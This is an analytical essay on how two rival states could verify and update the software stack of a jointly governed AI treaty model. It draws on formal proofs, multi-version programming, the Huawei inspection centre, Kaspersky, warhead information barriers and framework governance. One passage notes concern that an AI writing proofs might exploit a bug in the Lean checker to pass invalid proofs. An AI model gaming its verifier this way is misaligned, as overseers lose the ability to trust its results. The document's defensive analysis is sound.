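AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal-proof company. Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests libraries by feeding them random input. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

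OSS-Fuzz uses small test programs that pass input to a library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for 239 of these programs, Claude proved that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). The proofs assume a RISC-V processor, a simplified model of Linux, a fixed amount of memory and a program that does one thing at a time. Claude also patched bugs it found. Rocq checked all the proofs, and the work took a few weeks.

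This would help a treaty model, because the inspected state may control the images that the model's libraries open, and a memory error could let a malicious image take over the program. But the treaty program in which one changed byte clears every violator would also satisfy this property, because it would exit normally on every input. A proof would rule out that change only if it also showed that the program gives the right answer, for example that the program reports a violation exactly when a state has deployed more than 700 missiles and bombers.

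Few data centres use RISC-V processors, but the security company Zellic has begun similar work on x86, the Intel-type processors in most servers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, compares versions of the standard function for checking whether two pieces of text match. The function takes 14 instructions in a simple RISC-V library and 316 in the common Linux library on the x86 processor Zellic chose. The Linux version is longer because its programmers optimized it for speed. The first x86 proof covers one complete program and assumes that exact model of processor. Two states that chose simple hardware and simple libraries would therefore have much less to prove.

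Proofs can establish more than the absence of crashes. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AI agents proved security properties of the library behind the Signal messaging protocol, including that someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. The proofs are about the library's unmodified machine code and run to about 6.5 million lines. They rely on about 26,000 lines that people must trust, which describe the processor and the properties. That is more than 25 times the length of Karpathy's inference program, but the states could reuse the description of the processor for other programs.

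### Proofs for AI arithmetic

*Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, November 2026) describes Nvidia's PTX instructions in the proof language Lean and uses that description to prove that simple versions of three important pieces of a language model are correct. The first multiplies tables of numbers, the second computes attention (how much each word should depend on the others), and the third handles models that use only part of their weights for each token.

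An AI can write both the kernel and the proof without anyone having to trust it, but people still have to trust the formula for what the kernel should compute, the conditions on its input, the description of PTX, and Lean's checker. They must also trust the software that turns PTX into machine code, such as ptxas, in which Lebar found many faults. The kernels were also simple, and a proof about them doesn't cover the faster kernels in cuBLAS.

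Rounding makes these proofs harder. A proof that treated numbers as exact would allow rewrites that change a chip's results, as TVM's merging of constants did. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) addresses floating-point arithmetic directly. Fixed-point arithmetic would make the proofs easier, because whole numbers that fit in memory obey the ordinary rules of algebra for addition and multiplication.

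Machine-learning compilers are harder to prove correct. *TensorRight* (2025) automatically verifies rules for rewriting a model's graph. *TorchProbe* (2023) describes a verified system for optimizing programs in a small, specialized language. It also describes a system that checks the output of MLIR, a widely used compiler toolkit, much as Sewell and his colleagues checked GCC's. It warns that these compilers change so fast that their proofs need constant revision. A treaty that kept to one version of its compiler would avoid much of that work, but nobody appears to have proved a complete production compiler such as XLA correct.

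### Do independent programs fail independently?

If the states have no proof that a program is correct, they could each write their own version and compare the answers. If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both will fail on one input in a million.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities separately wrote the same program, which used simulated radar reflections to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the experiment began. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

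Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, and eight failed together on two tests. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on only about 126 tests.

The published counts also allow a rough calculation of how much a second program would have helped.

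| Average over the 27 programs | Failures per million tests |
|---|---|
| One program | 702 |
| Both programs in a pair, if failures were independent | 0.4 |
| Both programs in a pair, as observed | 13 |

A second program therefore cut undetected failures by a factor of at least 54, but independence would have promised a factor of nearly 2,000. (The true benefit was probably somewhat larger, because two programs that fail on the same test may give different wrong answers, which a comparison would catch.)

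The shared failures mostly came from the difficulty of the problem. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give wrong answers in close cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points can form a straight line in either of two ways. The pairs that failed together often came from different universities, so having the same teacher can't explain their shared failures.

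Knight and Leveson caution that the result may not apply to other programs. Theirs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, and most of the students who wrote them had little professional experience. C compilers seem to behave differently. In random tests, Yang, Chen and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. They suspect this is because most bugs occur in a compiler's internal representation of a program, which each team designs differently.

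Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment could justify assuming that programs fail independently when failures must be extremely rare. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that two programs fail together less than once in a billion inputs would take about three billion tests without a joint failure.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports renewed interest in the method now that AI can write extra versions cheaply. Two versions from the same AI model could easily share its misunderstandings, and American and Chinese models have probably learned from much of the same public code. The two states would do better to use different methods as well as different programmers. For example, one could measure movement near the chain from the radar image, while the other ran a language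 model.

Independent versions still give good protection against planted back doors, but a rival could search for an image that both versions misread.

### The specification, the checker and the chip

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may itself be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes the main difficulty. Suppose the specification for a treaty program counts a missile as deployed only if it has a declared serial number. A program that ignored every undeclared missile could then be proved correct. Both states would therefore have to read the specification as carefully as they read the treaty.

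Matrix multiplication has an exact definition, so a proof could show that the software applies the agreed weights correctly. It could not show that the weights recognize every truck. That would require a complete specification for the model, and no one can define what a truck crossing a chain looks like in every possible radar image.

A program proved correct also depends on supporting software that the proof may not cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how feeding random input to a verified version of zlib, the compression library, exposed a memory error. The error was in the runtime code that Lean adds to its programs, which was outside the proof.

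The states must trust the proof checker too. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, because a small checker will reject any invalid proof. But Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, notes that when people discuss new Lean proofs, they now consider whether an AI exploited a bug in the checker. An infected compiler could also produce a checker that accepts a false proof. Each state could reduce this risk by writing its own checker from Lean's published rules and running every proof through it.

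Finally, a proof about machine code applies only if the chip follows the instructions as described in the proof. A hidden circuit could make the chip behave differently, so the states would still have to run the program on a processor from each country and compare the results.

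## How governments have inspected software they did not trust

Governments have spent years examining foreign software and equipment they had reason to distrust, though rival states have not yet inspected an AI model together. Britain set up a laboratory to read the source code of Huawei's telephone-network equipment. Microsoft and Kaspersky opened rooms where officials could read their source code. Britain and Norway designed a device for checking nuclear warheads, and two Princeton researchers built another around a 1970s processor. These cases differ in what the inspectors could see and rebuild, and in what happened when the supplier changed something.

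### Britain's Huawei laboratory

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned it, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) directed its technical work, and its staff needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers. An oversight board, chaired by the head of the NCSC with a Huawei executive as deputy, reported on it every year. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019), the centre had 38 staff and a building that Huawei had approved to hold all its source code.

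The inspectors wanted to show that the source they read had produced the executables running in British networks. They would accept files that differed, as long as Huawei could explain the differences. Their first attempt, in 2011, failed because Huawei's staff in China had been sending only the source for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the rest in December 2016, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *annual report 2020* (2020), and delivered it during 2017. By then, the inspectors had been reviewing incomplete source for about seven years. The board noted in 2018 that every new package contained more code than the one it replaced.

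Having all the source code was still not enough. The NCSC and the centre asked Huawei to analyse four products as a trial. After a lot of work, Huawei and the centre could repeatably build one of them, a piece of broadband equipment. No British operator could install that version because it depended on versions of other software that the operators did not have.

The centre then investigated why the builds kept failing. Huawei's engineers compiled products inside virtual machines (simulated computers) that should have started empty but contained old source code and leftovers from earlier builds. They had installed some tools several times. Many tools were long out of support, and some produced different output from the same input. The centre could not recreate many of these set-ups in Banbury. By early 2019 the board doubted that the matching work was worth continuing before Huawei had redesigned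 its whole build process.

By the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight builds. The NCSC did not expect the success to last, because Huawei had treated each build as a special project for Britain. Huawei promised to make matching possible for every official release it sold to British carriers from December 2020.

Matching eight builds had taken nine years, even with a supplier that wanted to keep its customers. The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects it found. A failed match was therefore almost no evidence of sabotage. If, for example, 95% of honest builds and 98% of sabotaged ones fail to match, a failure multiplies the odds of sabotage by only 1.03.

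### Seventy copies of one library

The inspectors learned much more from reading the code than from trying to rebuild it. In the software for a 4G base station, they looked for OpenSSL, a library that encrypts network connections. They found 70 complete copies of four versions, and 304 partial copies of 14 versions. Anyone fixing a security hole in OpenSSL would have had to find and repair every affected copy.

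Huawei cut the number of complete copies of OpenSSL to six in a later release, but that release still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

Some of the code was also misleading. Programs written in C often copy data with the function `memcpy`, which will write past the end of the space set aside for it if the programmer makes a mistake. A safer version also takes the size of that space and does not write beyond it. The inspectors found definitions that made the compiler substitute the ordinary `memcpy` for a function with "SAFE" in its name, discarding the size. A reviewer who saw only the safe name would have thought the code was fine. The HCSEC Oversight Board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

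Another problem was an operating system Huawei had bought from another company. All its programs shared one area of memory, so a flaw in any of them could expose the rest. Its maker was due to end normal support in 2020, years before Huawei planned to retire the products that used it. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), Huawei and the operators updated or replaced 17% of the affected circuit boards by the end of 2019 and another 35% during 2020. A further 23% reached the end of their supported life, leaving 25% still to deal with. Two states that approve a software stack should check when support for each dependency ends, because that date may force an update that neither side wants.

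### Patches, and who hears about flaws first

The NCSC wanted Huawei to supply every British operator with the same version of each product, so that the centre would need to inspect it only once. In 2019 Britain's four operators were running five versions of one 5G base station. Huawei said all five came from a single product line, but the patches that distinguished them were so large that the centre had to examine each version separately.

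The centre aimed to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years. This was a reasonable use of 38 people, but a product could change several times between inspections.

Fixes could also create new problems. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in equipment that connects homes to broadband. Huawei patched them on time, but the patch added a command that switched off a set of backup protections. The HCSEC Oversight Board blamed poor engineering, though two rival states might not have agreed on the cause.

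When the centre found a flaw, it normally told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If the flaw was of national importance, it could withhold the full details from Huawei until Britain had protected itself, as it did in 2019. Withholding details is sensible when one government inspects one supplier, but two rival states would find it as hard to accept as LiteLLM's practice of sending some customers a fix early.

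### How American sanctions undermined the inspections

Although the board had offered only "limited assurance" for two years, the NCSC advised operators in January 2020 that they could use Huawei equipment within limits. It changed its advice after the United States tightened its sanctions that May, so the inspectors' findings were not the only reason Britain excluded Huawei from its 5G networks.

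The new rules restricted Huawei-designed chips made with American technology. The NCSC expected Huawei either to redesign its products around other companies' chips or to hurriedly develop new design and manufacturing tools. These tools would be untested, and the centre might never be able to gain confidence in them. The sanctions could also have stopped Huawei from sending designs and executables to the centre in Banbury, because it belonged to a company on the American blacklist. To avoid this, Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a separate company in November 2020.

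In July 2020 the British government announced that operators must remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Legal notices made this binding on 35 operators (UK government, *Huawei legal notices issued*, 2022). TelcoTitans reports that the government has since closed its Huawei oversight committee (*UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*). Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, says it still collects information on operators' progress (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026).

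The centre reported several hundred flaws and other problems in 2018 alone, which allowed operators to protect their networks against them. But the inspections depended on a supply chain that a third country could disrupt. In an agreement between Washington and Beijing, the country with that power would be one of the parties. The agreement would have to exempt inspection materials and approved updates from each side's export controls. Otherwise, a change in trade policy could end the inspections.

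Inspectors' freedom to choose what they examine also needs protection. In 2020 a contractual matter limited the NCSC's choice of products in practice, and the oversight board insisted that the NCSC be free to choose.

### Reading rooms at Microsoft and Kaspersky

In 2003 Microsoft began letting approved governments read the Windows source code, and Russia and China were among the first to sign up. From 2014 it also opened "transparency centers", including one in Beijing, where officials could study the code but not take copies away.

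China still had doubts about Microsoft's software after gaining access to the source code in 2003. In May 2014 the government excluded Windows 8 from a round of official computer purchases. Xinhua, the state news agency, linked the decision to Microsoft ending support for Windows XP, which many Chinese computers still used. China could inspect the source code, but it had no say over when Microsoft would stop issuing security fixes.

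In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove the products of Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. Kaspersky responded by offering to let outsiders inspect its source code, and opened its first centre for this in Zurich in 2018. Visitors could read the code and examine past updates and the rules for detecting viruses. Kaspersky went further than Huawei by also letting them compile the source and compare the result with the released product, an option the Banbury inspectors had struggled for years to get.

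Governments continued to warn against or ban Kaspersky's products anyway. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany's cybersecurity agency advised against using them. In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned the company from selling its antivirus software to Americans, and from updating it after 29 September.

Kaspersky has always denied helping any government to spy. The US Commerce Department argued that the Russian government could compel the company to misuse its antivirus software, which can read nearly every file on a computer and receives new instructions several times a day. This argument did not depend on finding a back door. A visitor to Zurich could check the code already released, but not the updates that Moscow might later order the company to send.

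Kaspersky used this power for a harmless purpose in September 2024, shortly before the ban on updates took effect. Through its update system, it removed its software from many American customers' computers and installed another company's antivirus program. It had emailed customers about the change, but some said the new program was a complete surprise.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, an American AI company, a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government had refused to accept any restrictions.

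On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A month earlier, a federal court in California had ruled against a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

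The two decisions concern different laws, so they don't directly contradict each other. The Californian ruling is a reminder that a government can label a supplier a security risk for reasons that have little to do with security. But the appeals court's reasoning matters for a jointly governed model. If Washington sees a danger in an American company's power over a model that the Pentagon uses, it is unlikely to accept a Chinese company's power over a treaty model. Beijing would presumably feel the same about Anthropic or Nvidia. Letting each side read the code would not remove this objection, because the objection is to changes the supplier might make later.

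### A red light or a green light

Suppose a country promises to dismantle a nuclear warhead and presents inspectors with a sealed container. Gamma rays from the container could show whether there is a warhead inside, but a full measurement could also reveal the warhead's design. An information barrier solves this problem by taking the measurement, comparing it with an agreed standard and showing only a red or green light.

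The inspectors then have to trust the machine's light, but Alexander Glaser, a physicist at Princeton, points out in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that a country that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can make the light turn green whenever it likes. If the inspectors brought their own machine, the host would worry that it was secretly recording the warhead's design.

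Britain and Norway began working on this together in 2007. They agreed on one design, and each built a prototype from ordinary commercial components. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes a trial in June 2009 in which the countries swapped roles. Norway pretended to own nuclear weapons, and radioactive cobalt stood in for the warhead. Both prototypes worked and deleted their measurements as soon as the light came on.

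The countries later adapted the device to plutonium. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) explains that the device tests whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold, without revealing the ratio. The engineers wrote the software twice, once in the programming language Ada and once in assembly code, to learn which would be easier to authenticate. Ada is easier to read, but it requires inspectors to trust a compiler. An assembler is much simpler than a compiler, so it has fewer places to hide a back door.

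### Why inspectors choose the units at random

In these exercises, the host supplied and operated all the equipment used near the pretend weapon. To make this acceptable to inspectors, the host can let them choose at random which units to use and which to take apart. A UK government presentation (2012) lists random selection and confirmatory inspection among the terms the host accepted in a second exercise, in 2010.

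Suppose the host delivers ten identical devices. The inspectors pick one to use and five to dismantle, and assume that dismantling always exposes an alteration. If the host has altered one device, there is a 10% chance that the inspectors will use it and a 50% chance that they will take it apart. If the host alters three, the chance that they use an altered one rises to 30%. But the host succeeds only if all five dismantled devices are clean, and the chance of both is

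3/10 × 21/126 = 5%.

There are 126 ways to choose five of the nine remaining devices, and 21 of them avoid the two altered ones. Altering more devices therefore makes cheating less likely to succeed and raises the host's chance of being caught from 50% to about 92%.

The British and Norwegian device was modular, so the host could also swap out any part at the inspectors' request and let them examine it. After a measurement, they could examine every module except the one that had processed the secret data. A cheat would be most likely to hide something in that module, so the inspectors have to choose parts to examine at random, before the measurement.

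Neither exercise fully tested these safeguards. In 2009 nobody authenticated the equipment that the host supplied. In 2010 the host would not discuss how it had built the container, and the inspectors could not rule out a faked measurement. In 2015 both governments described the device as a research tool that would be difficult to use in a real inspection.

### A processor that people can understand

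Almost 30 years of research had produced no widely accepted information barrier, according to *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019), partly because it is hard to prove that a complicated device has no hidden switch. Kütt and Glaser built theirs around the 6502, the processor of the Apple II home computer, which has only about 3,500 transistors. Its designers in the 1970s could hardly have planned to deceive a warhead inspector four decades later. Manufacturers have made the chip for more than 40 years, and its inner workings are so well known that each side can buy and inspect its own, according to Hackaday (2018).

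The researchers connected an Apple IIe to a standard radiation detector through a circuit board whose design they published. The computer sorts gamma rays by energy, counts them and compares the counts with those from a reference object, using a chi-squared test:

χ² = Σ (measured − expected)² / expected.

If the reference gives 400, 900 and 100 counts in three energy bands, an object with 410, 870 and 105 scores 0.25 + 1 + 0.25 = 1.5, and one with 460, 810 and 130 scores 9 + 9 + 9 = 27. Random variation would push a matching object's score above 7.8 only about once in 20 tests, so the device could show green for the first object and red for the second. Kütt and Glaser found in tests that the Apple IIe could detect subtle differences within two or three minutes.

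### What would work for a large model

| Precedent | What outsiders could see | What they could rebuild | Updates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei centre | Source for British products, incomplete until 2017 | Eight builds by the end of 2019 | Frequent, large and different for each operator | Many flaws found, but only "limited assurance" |
| Microsoft and Kaspersky centres | Source code; at Kaspersky, past updates too | Kaspersky's products | The company decided | Bans and exclusions continued |
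| UK–Norway device | The whole design, which both countries had agreed | Everything; each built a prototype | Not part of the trials | Worked in tests, but not ready for real inspections |
| Princeton device | A published board design and a well-known processor | The board; both sides can buy the processor | Not part of the trials | A working prototype |

The warhead devices come closest to what two rivals need, but mainly because they do so little. An Nvidia H100 has about 80 billion transistors, over 20 million times as many as a 6502, and no treaty model could run on a 6502. A simple processor could still do smaller jobs around the model, such as hashing the traffic in Cankaya's plan or comparing two finished answers. The two states could design those parts together from the start, as Britain and Norway did, but they can't do that with PyTorch or a graphics chip, which already exist and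 have millions of other users.

Random selection helps only if inspectors can recognize an altered unit when they take it apart, which they can do with a simple circuit board but not with an advanced chip. It also works best when the inspectors use only a few units out of many, because a data centre that uses all 10,000 of its chips is certain to use any altered one. Sampling adds nothing for software, since a hash can confirm that every copy is the same.

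Restricting the output to a red or green light would also work well for a treaty model. If the model could answer only "violation" or "no violation", each answer would reveal at most one bit of secret information, provided that nobody could learn anything from its timing. But an accused state would get no reasons to respond to. Inspectors could use the light to decide which sites need a closer look, and leave any accusation to people.

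The Huawei centre's record is the best guide to inspecting updates, and it is discouraging. Its 38 staff completed 39 product evaluations in 2018, or about one per person. If a treaty model's stack had eight separately supplied layers and each changed monthly, inspectors would have 96 updates a year to check. AI tools can now do much of the code reading, but Huawei's disordered builds were a separate problem that the company itself had to fix. Two states could avoid the worst build problems by installing only updates that both could build beforehand. For closed layers, they could only test the new version and compare its results with those of an independent stack.

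Britain and Norway distinguish trust, a belief about the other side's intentions, from confidence, which comes from evidence. They point out that states can trust each other very little and still be confident of detecting a violation. Reading Kaspersky's source could give a visitor confidence in one version of the product, but future versions would still require trust. A state could rely on confidence alone only if it could keep running the old version when it refused a new one. The NCSC saw the same need in 2020, when it recommended that Britain develop its own ability to maintain Huawei's equipment in case the company could no longer supply fixes.

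## How two states could decide on an update

A state that refuses an update needs someone to maintain the version it keeps. The two states would therefore have to settle who controls their software before they could sensibly decide on any one update. Among the layers both can read, control of the framework is the hardest to settle, because frameworks are large and change daily, and the main ones are all legally based in one of the two countries.

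### Who runs PyTorch, MindSpore and PaddlePaddle

In September 2022, Meta handed PyTorch to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation, an American non-profit. Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022) lists the first board members as AMD, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, all American companies. Under *The PyTorch Foundation Charter* (Linux Foundation, 2025), Meta had more votes in the first year than everyone else combined, but since September 2025 each board member has had one vote.

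Chinese companies now sit on the board too. Alibaba Cloud and the chip designer Cambricon joined the foundation in 2026. Each has one seat on the board and one on the technical advisory council, according to the Linux Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* (2026). Huawei has been a member since 2023.

The charter keeps PyTorch's board out of technical management, including the rules on who may change the code. The board can replace the lead maintainer, but only with four-fifths of its votes, and it can't amend the charter without the Linux Foundation's consent. A board seat therefore carries less power than *刚刚，寒武纪拿下PyTorch最高席位，与英伟达同桌* (2026) suggests. The article, from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes the board as the body that decides which features enter PyTorch's main code.

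Chinese engineers have more influence through the code they write. Cambricon has contributed to seven core parts of PyTorch, including the compiler, and more than 250 Chinese organizations contribute to the foundation's projects. This might reassure Beijing a little, though it would also give Washington a reason to read those contributions closely.

MindSpore is much more clearly Chinese. Its technical committee page lists 13 maintainers and gives employers for six of them, three at Huawei and three at Chinese research institutions. An older MindSpore governance document allowed each organization only one representative on the committee that decides releases, a limit the current committee doesn't seem to follow. According to its own page, PaddlePaddle grew out of the research and products of Baidu, the Chinese search company. Outsiders can propose changes to PaddlePaddle, but the contact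 address on an older copy of its community page is a Baidu mailbox.

### The Linux maintainers removed in October 2024

Open projects also have to obey the law where their maintainers live. On 18 October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, proposed removing a group of Russian programmers from the list of people who maintain parts of the Linux kernel. There were 11 of them, according to The Insider's *11 Russians removed from Linux kernel software development project*. Kroah-Hartman cited "various compliance requirements" and said the programmers could return if they provided "sufficient documentation". Another maintainer, Geert Uytterhoeven (2024), replied that this was very vague and he feared it would open the door to abuse.

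Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, answered critics by asking whether they expected a Finn to support Russian aggression. A day later another maintainer, James Bottomley, published the lawyers' advice, which It's FOSS quotes. Under that advice, anyone whose employer was on the US Treasury's SDN list of sanctioned people and organizations, or belonged to a company on it, could not be a maintainer, and "our ability to collaborate with you will be subject to restrictions". heise's *Dismissed Linux maintainers* reports that Bottomley said the project could not ignore American law because its infrastructure and many of its maintainers are in the United States. To return, a programmer had to show that his employer was not on the list.

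Huawei's engineers kept their positions because the American restrictions on Huawei come from a different list, which governs exports. The Linux Foundation's *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (2025) stresses that export controls and sanctions are separate programmes. It also notes that the Treasury sometimes adds hundreds of names to its sanctions in a week. PyTorch's charter could not prevent the Treasury from adding Huawei or Cambricon.

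Under the same guidance, maintainers could accept an unrequested patch from a sanctioned company's engineer if it fixed a general bug, but they should not discuss it with the engineer. They probably could not accept a driver for the company's own chips, even from a third party acting on its behalf. The Linux Foundation admits that the law is unclear, because the Treasury has never said how it applies to open source. If Washington sanctioned Huawei in this way, a Huawei engineer could still report a flaw that made a treaty model running on Huawei's chips misread images, but PyTorch's American maintainers could not safely ask a follow-up question.

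Some projects have gone further than the Linux kernel. In August 2024 the OpenTofu project, which makes a tool for setting up cloud servers, blocked Russian internet addresses and refused all contributions from Russian developers, according to The New Stack's *Open Source Is Not Local Source, and the Case for Global Cooperation* (2025).

Sanctions don't remove the copies a country already has, so China could keep its last version of PyTorch and maintain it alone, but it would lose its influence over later versions. China also has its own sanctions laws and could just as easily forbid its companies to cooperate. An agreement would therefore need exemptions from both countries' sanctions, in addition to the export-control exemption that Britain's experience with Huawei suggests.

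### Five ways to choose a framework

| Choice | Who decides on changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One state's existing framework, such as MindSpore | Mostly one company in that state | The rival has little reason to accept it |
| PyTorch as its foundation publishes it | Its maintainers, subject to American law | One government can legally cut off the other's engineers |
| A joint fork: a copy of PyTorch that the two states maintain together | Both states | They must keep carrying over security fixes and can deadlock on any of them |
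| A small program written for the treaty | Both states | It runs one kind of model, and few outsiders use it and find its bugs |
| Two separate stacks whose answers must agree | Each state decides for its own | Twice the work, and people must settle disagreements |

A joint fork would take a lot of work if it tried to keep up with PyTorch. 新智元 notes that anyone with a private branch has to patch it again whenever the main version changes, and always lags behind. The two states could ignore new features and copy only the security fixes, but these would become harder to apply as the two versions diverged.

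Separate stacks look like the best choice, partly because the states then have fewer decisions to make together. If Beijing updates its own framework and the update corrupts an answer, Washington's stack will give a different one, so Washington needn't approve every change Beijing makes. Either state could use a small purpose-built program for its own stack. It would be better if they didn't both use PyTorch, since they would then share its flaws.

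The United States would still want to approve any Chinese software that handled American secrets, such as the program on the Chinese computer in Cankaya's sealed room. The Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew unarmed surveillance planes over each other's territory, is a precedent. Bucknall and colleagues describe how the observed country could inspect a plane before takeoff to check that it carried only the agreed sensors, or could supply its own plane. The United States and Russia used the treaty for years despite deep distrust, though both have since left it.

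Both stacks would have to share some software. If each state shrank the satellite images differently, for example, their models would receive different inputs. The states would have to decide together on updates to the image library, the weights and the rules for comparing answers.

### The case for freezing and the case for patching

The French technology site Clubic reported that more than 100,000 new software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of them, according to the security company VulnCheck. That is still about 1,400 flaws, and the low percentage is not very reassuring for a treaty model, because a state attacking a particular system might use a flaw that ordinary criminals had ignored.

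The best argument for freezing the software is that most of these flaws wouldn't matter. A treaty model can run without an internet connection, on files of a few agreed types, so a flaw in a web server or a video player wouldn't affect it. Both states have also already tested the frozen version, and every update gives somebody a chance to add malicious code, as the attackers did with xz and LiteLLM.

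There is also a strong case for patching. If the program is frozen, a rival has years to study the same code, and AI tools make flaws easier to find every year. The inspected state may also control what the satellites photograph, and perhaps some of the files. Once a flaw is public, neither state can be sure the other isn't using it.

The risk of letting in a back door depends heavily on the number of updates. Suppose each update has a 1-in-1,000 chance of carrying a back door that both states miss. A stack that takes 96 updates a year then has about a 9% chance of letting in at least one (1 − 0.999⁹⁶). With six updates a year, the chance is about 0.6%. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate why the states might compromise by fixing only the flaws that an attacker could reach.

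The states would have to agree on which flaws those are. A state that wants a patch could supply a file that makes a test copy of the treaty program crash or misbehave. Its rival could then try the file, so it would be hard for either state to invent an emergency. Failing to produce such a file would prove much less, because someone more skilled might still manage it. The states could also remove code they don't need, so that they never have to patch it. For example, if every satellite image arrives uncompressed, the program can leave out the decompression library.

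### One update, step by step

No two states have approved an update to a jointly governed model, so the following procedure combines methods people have used separately. The numbers are illustrative.

The image library opens satellite pictures and shrinks them for the model. Somebody discovers that a damaged file can make the library write outside its own memory. The library's maintainers publish a release that fixes this in 14 lines and includes another 600 lines to shrink large pictures faster. Washington proposes to install the release.

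1. Washington sends Beijing the changed source code, a damaged file that triggers the flaw, and a prediction of how the update will affect the model's answers. Both compare the code with the library's public repository.
2. Each state reads the changes and builds the library at home, using a compiler that both have accepted.
3. Each hashes its executable. Before revealing the result, it sends a second hash, made from the first and a random number, so that neither state can simply repeat what the other announces.
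4. If the executables match, each state runs 10,000 stored cases through the old and new versions on the same type of chip with the same settings.
5. They sort the results into identical outputs, changed numbers with the same verdict, and changed verdicts.

Both states must be allowed to see the stored cases, which might be commercial satellite images or scenes that inspectors staged with their own trucks. About half the cases should come from each country.

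The 600 new lines worry Beijing, so it asks for a second run with only the 14-line repair.

| Result | Whole release | Repair alone |
|---|---|---|
| Identical output | 9,640 | 10,000 |
| Changed numbers, same verdict | 348 | 0 |
| Changed verdict | 12 | 0 |

The repair behaves as it should. It affects only damaged files, so the answer for an undamaged file should stay the same, bit for bit. If Washington had predicted this and the answer had changed for even one undamaged picture, Beijing would have had good reason to stop and ask why.

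Finding no changes in 10,000 cases doesn't rule out changes in others. By the 3/*n* rule, the states can be 95% confident that the repair affects fewer than about 3 in 10,000 similar images, which could mean as many as 78 a year for a model that examines 260,000 images annually. If the repair contained a trigger that responds to one arrangement of reflectors, the sample would probably not include that arrangement. Engineers in both countries can get better evidence by reading the 14 lines of code very carefully.

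### What twelve changed verdicts could mean

Twelve changes in 10,000 is an observed rate of 0.12%, though the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 0.06% to 0.21%. That would mean about 160 to 550 changed verdicts a year. Some of the twelve changes may have corrected wrong verdicts, so the changes alone don't make the new version worse. The states can count the corrections because the stored cases have known answers.

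They should also look at the direction of the changes. Suppose all twelve went from an alert to no alert. If both directions were equally likely, a result this one-sided would happen only about once in 2,000 tries. But the reason could be innocent. In the toy model of the chain, for example, the new way of averaging pixels lowered the score slightly, and a change like that would push every close case the same way.

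The size of each change helps to distinguish these explanations. If eleven of the twelve pictures scored just above the toy model's alert threshold of 1 with the old version and just below it with the new one, the new averaging method probably explains them. If the twelfth fell from 1.30 to 0.95, it needs a different explanation. Engineers could run that picture through the 600 lines one step at a time and find where the score changed. They might find a bug in how the library handles very wide images or, far more seriously for the two states, code that looks for a pattern of reflectors.

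The sensible decision here is to install the repair and leave out the faster method, which a treaty model hardly needs. The states couldn't do this with Nvidia's driver, because they can't take it apart or rebuild most of it, so they would have to decide from the "whole release" column alone. An update to a library of GPU kernels might also change the numbers in nearly every case, so they would learn little from a large middle category.

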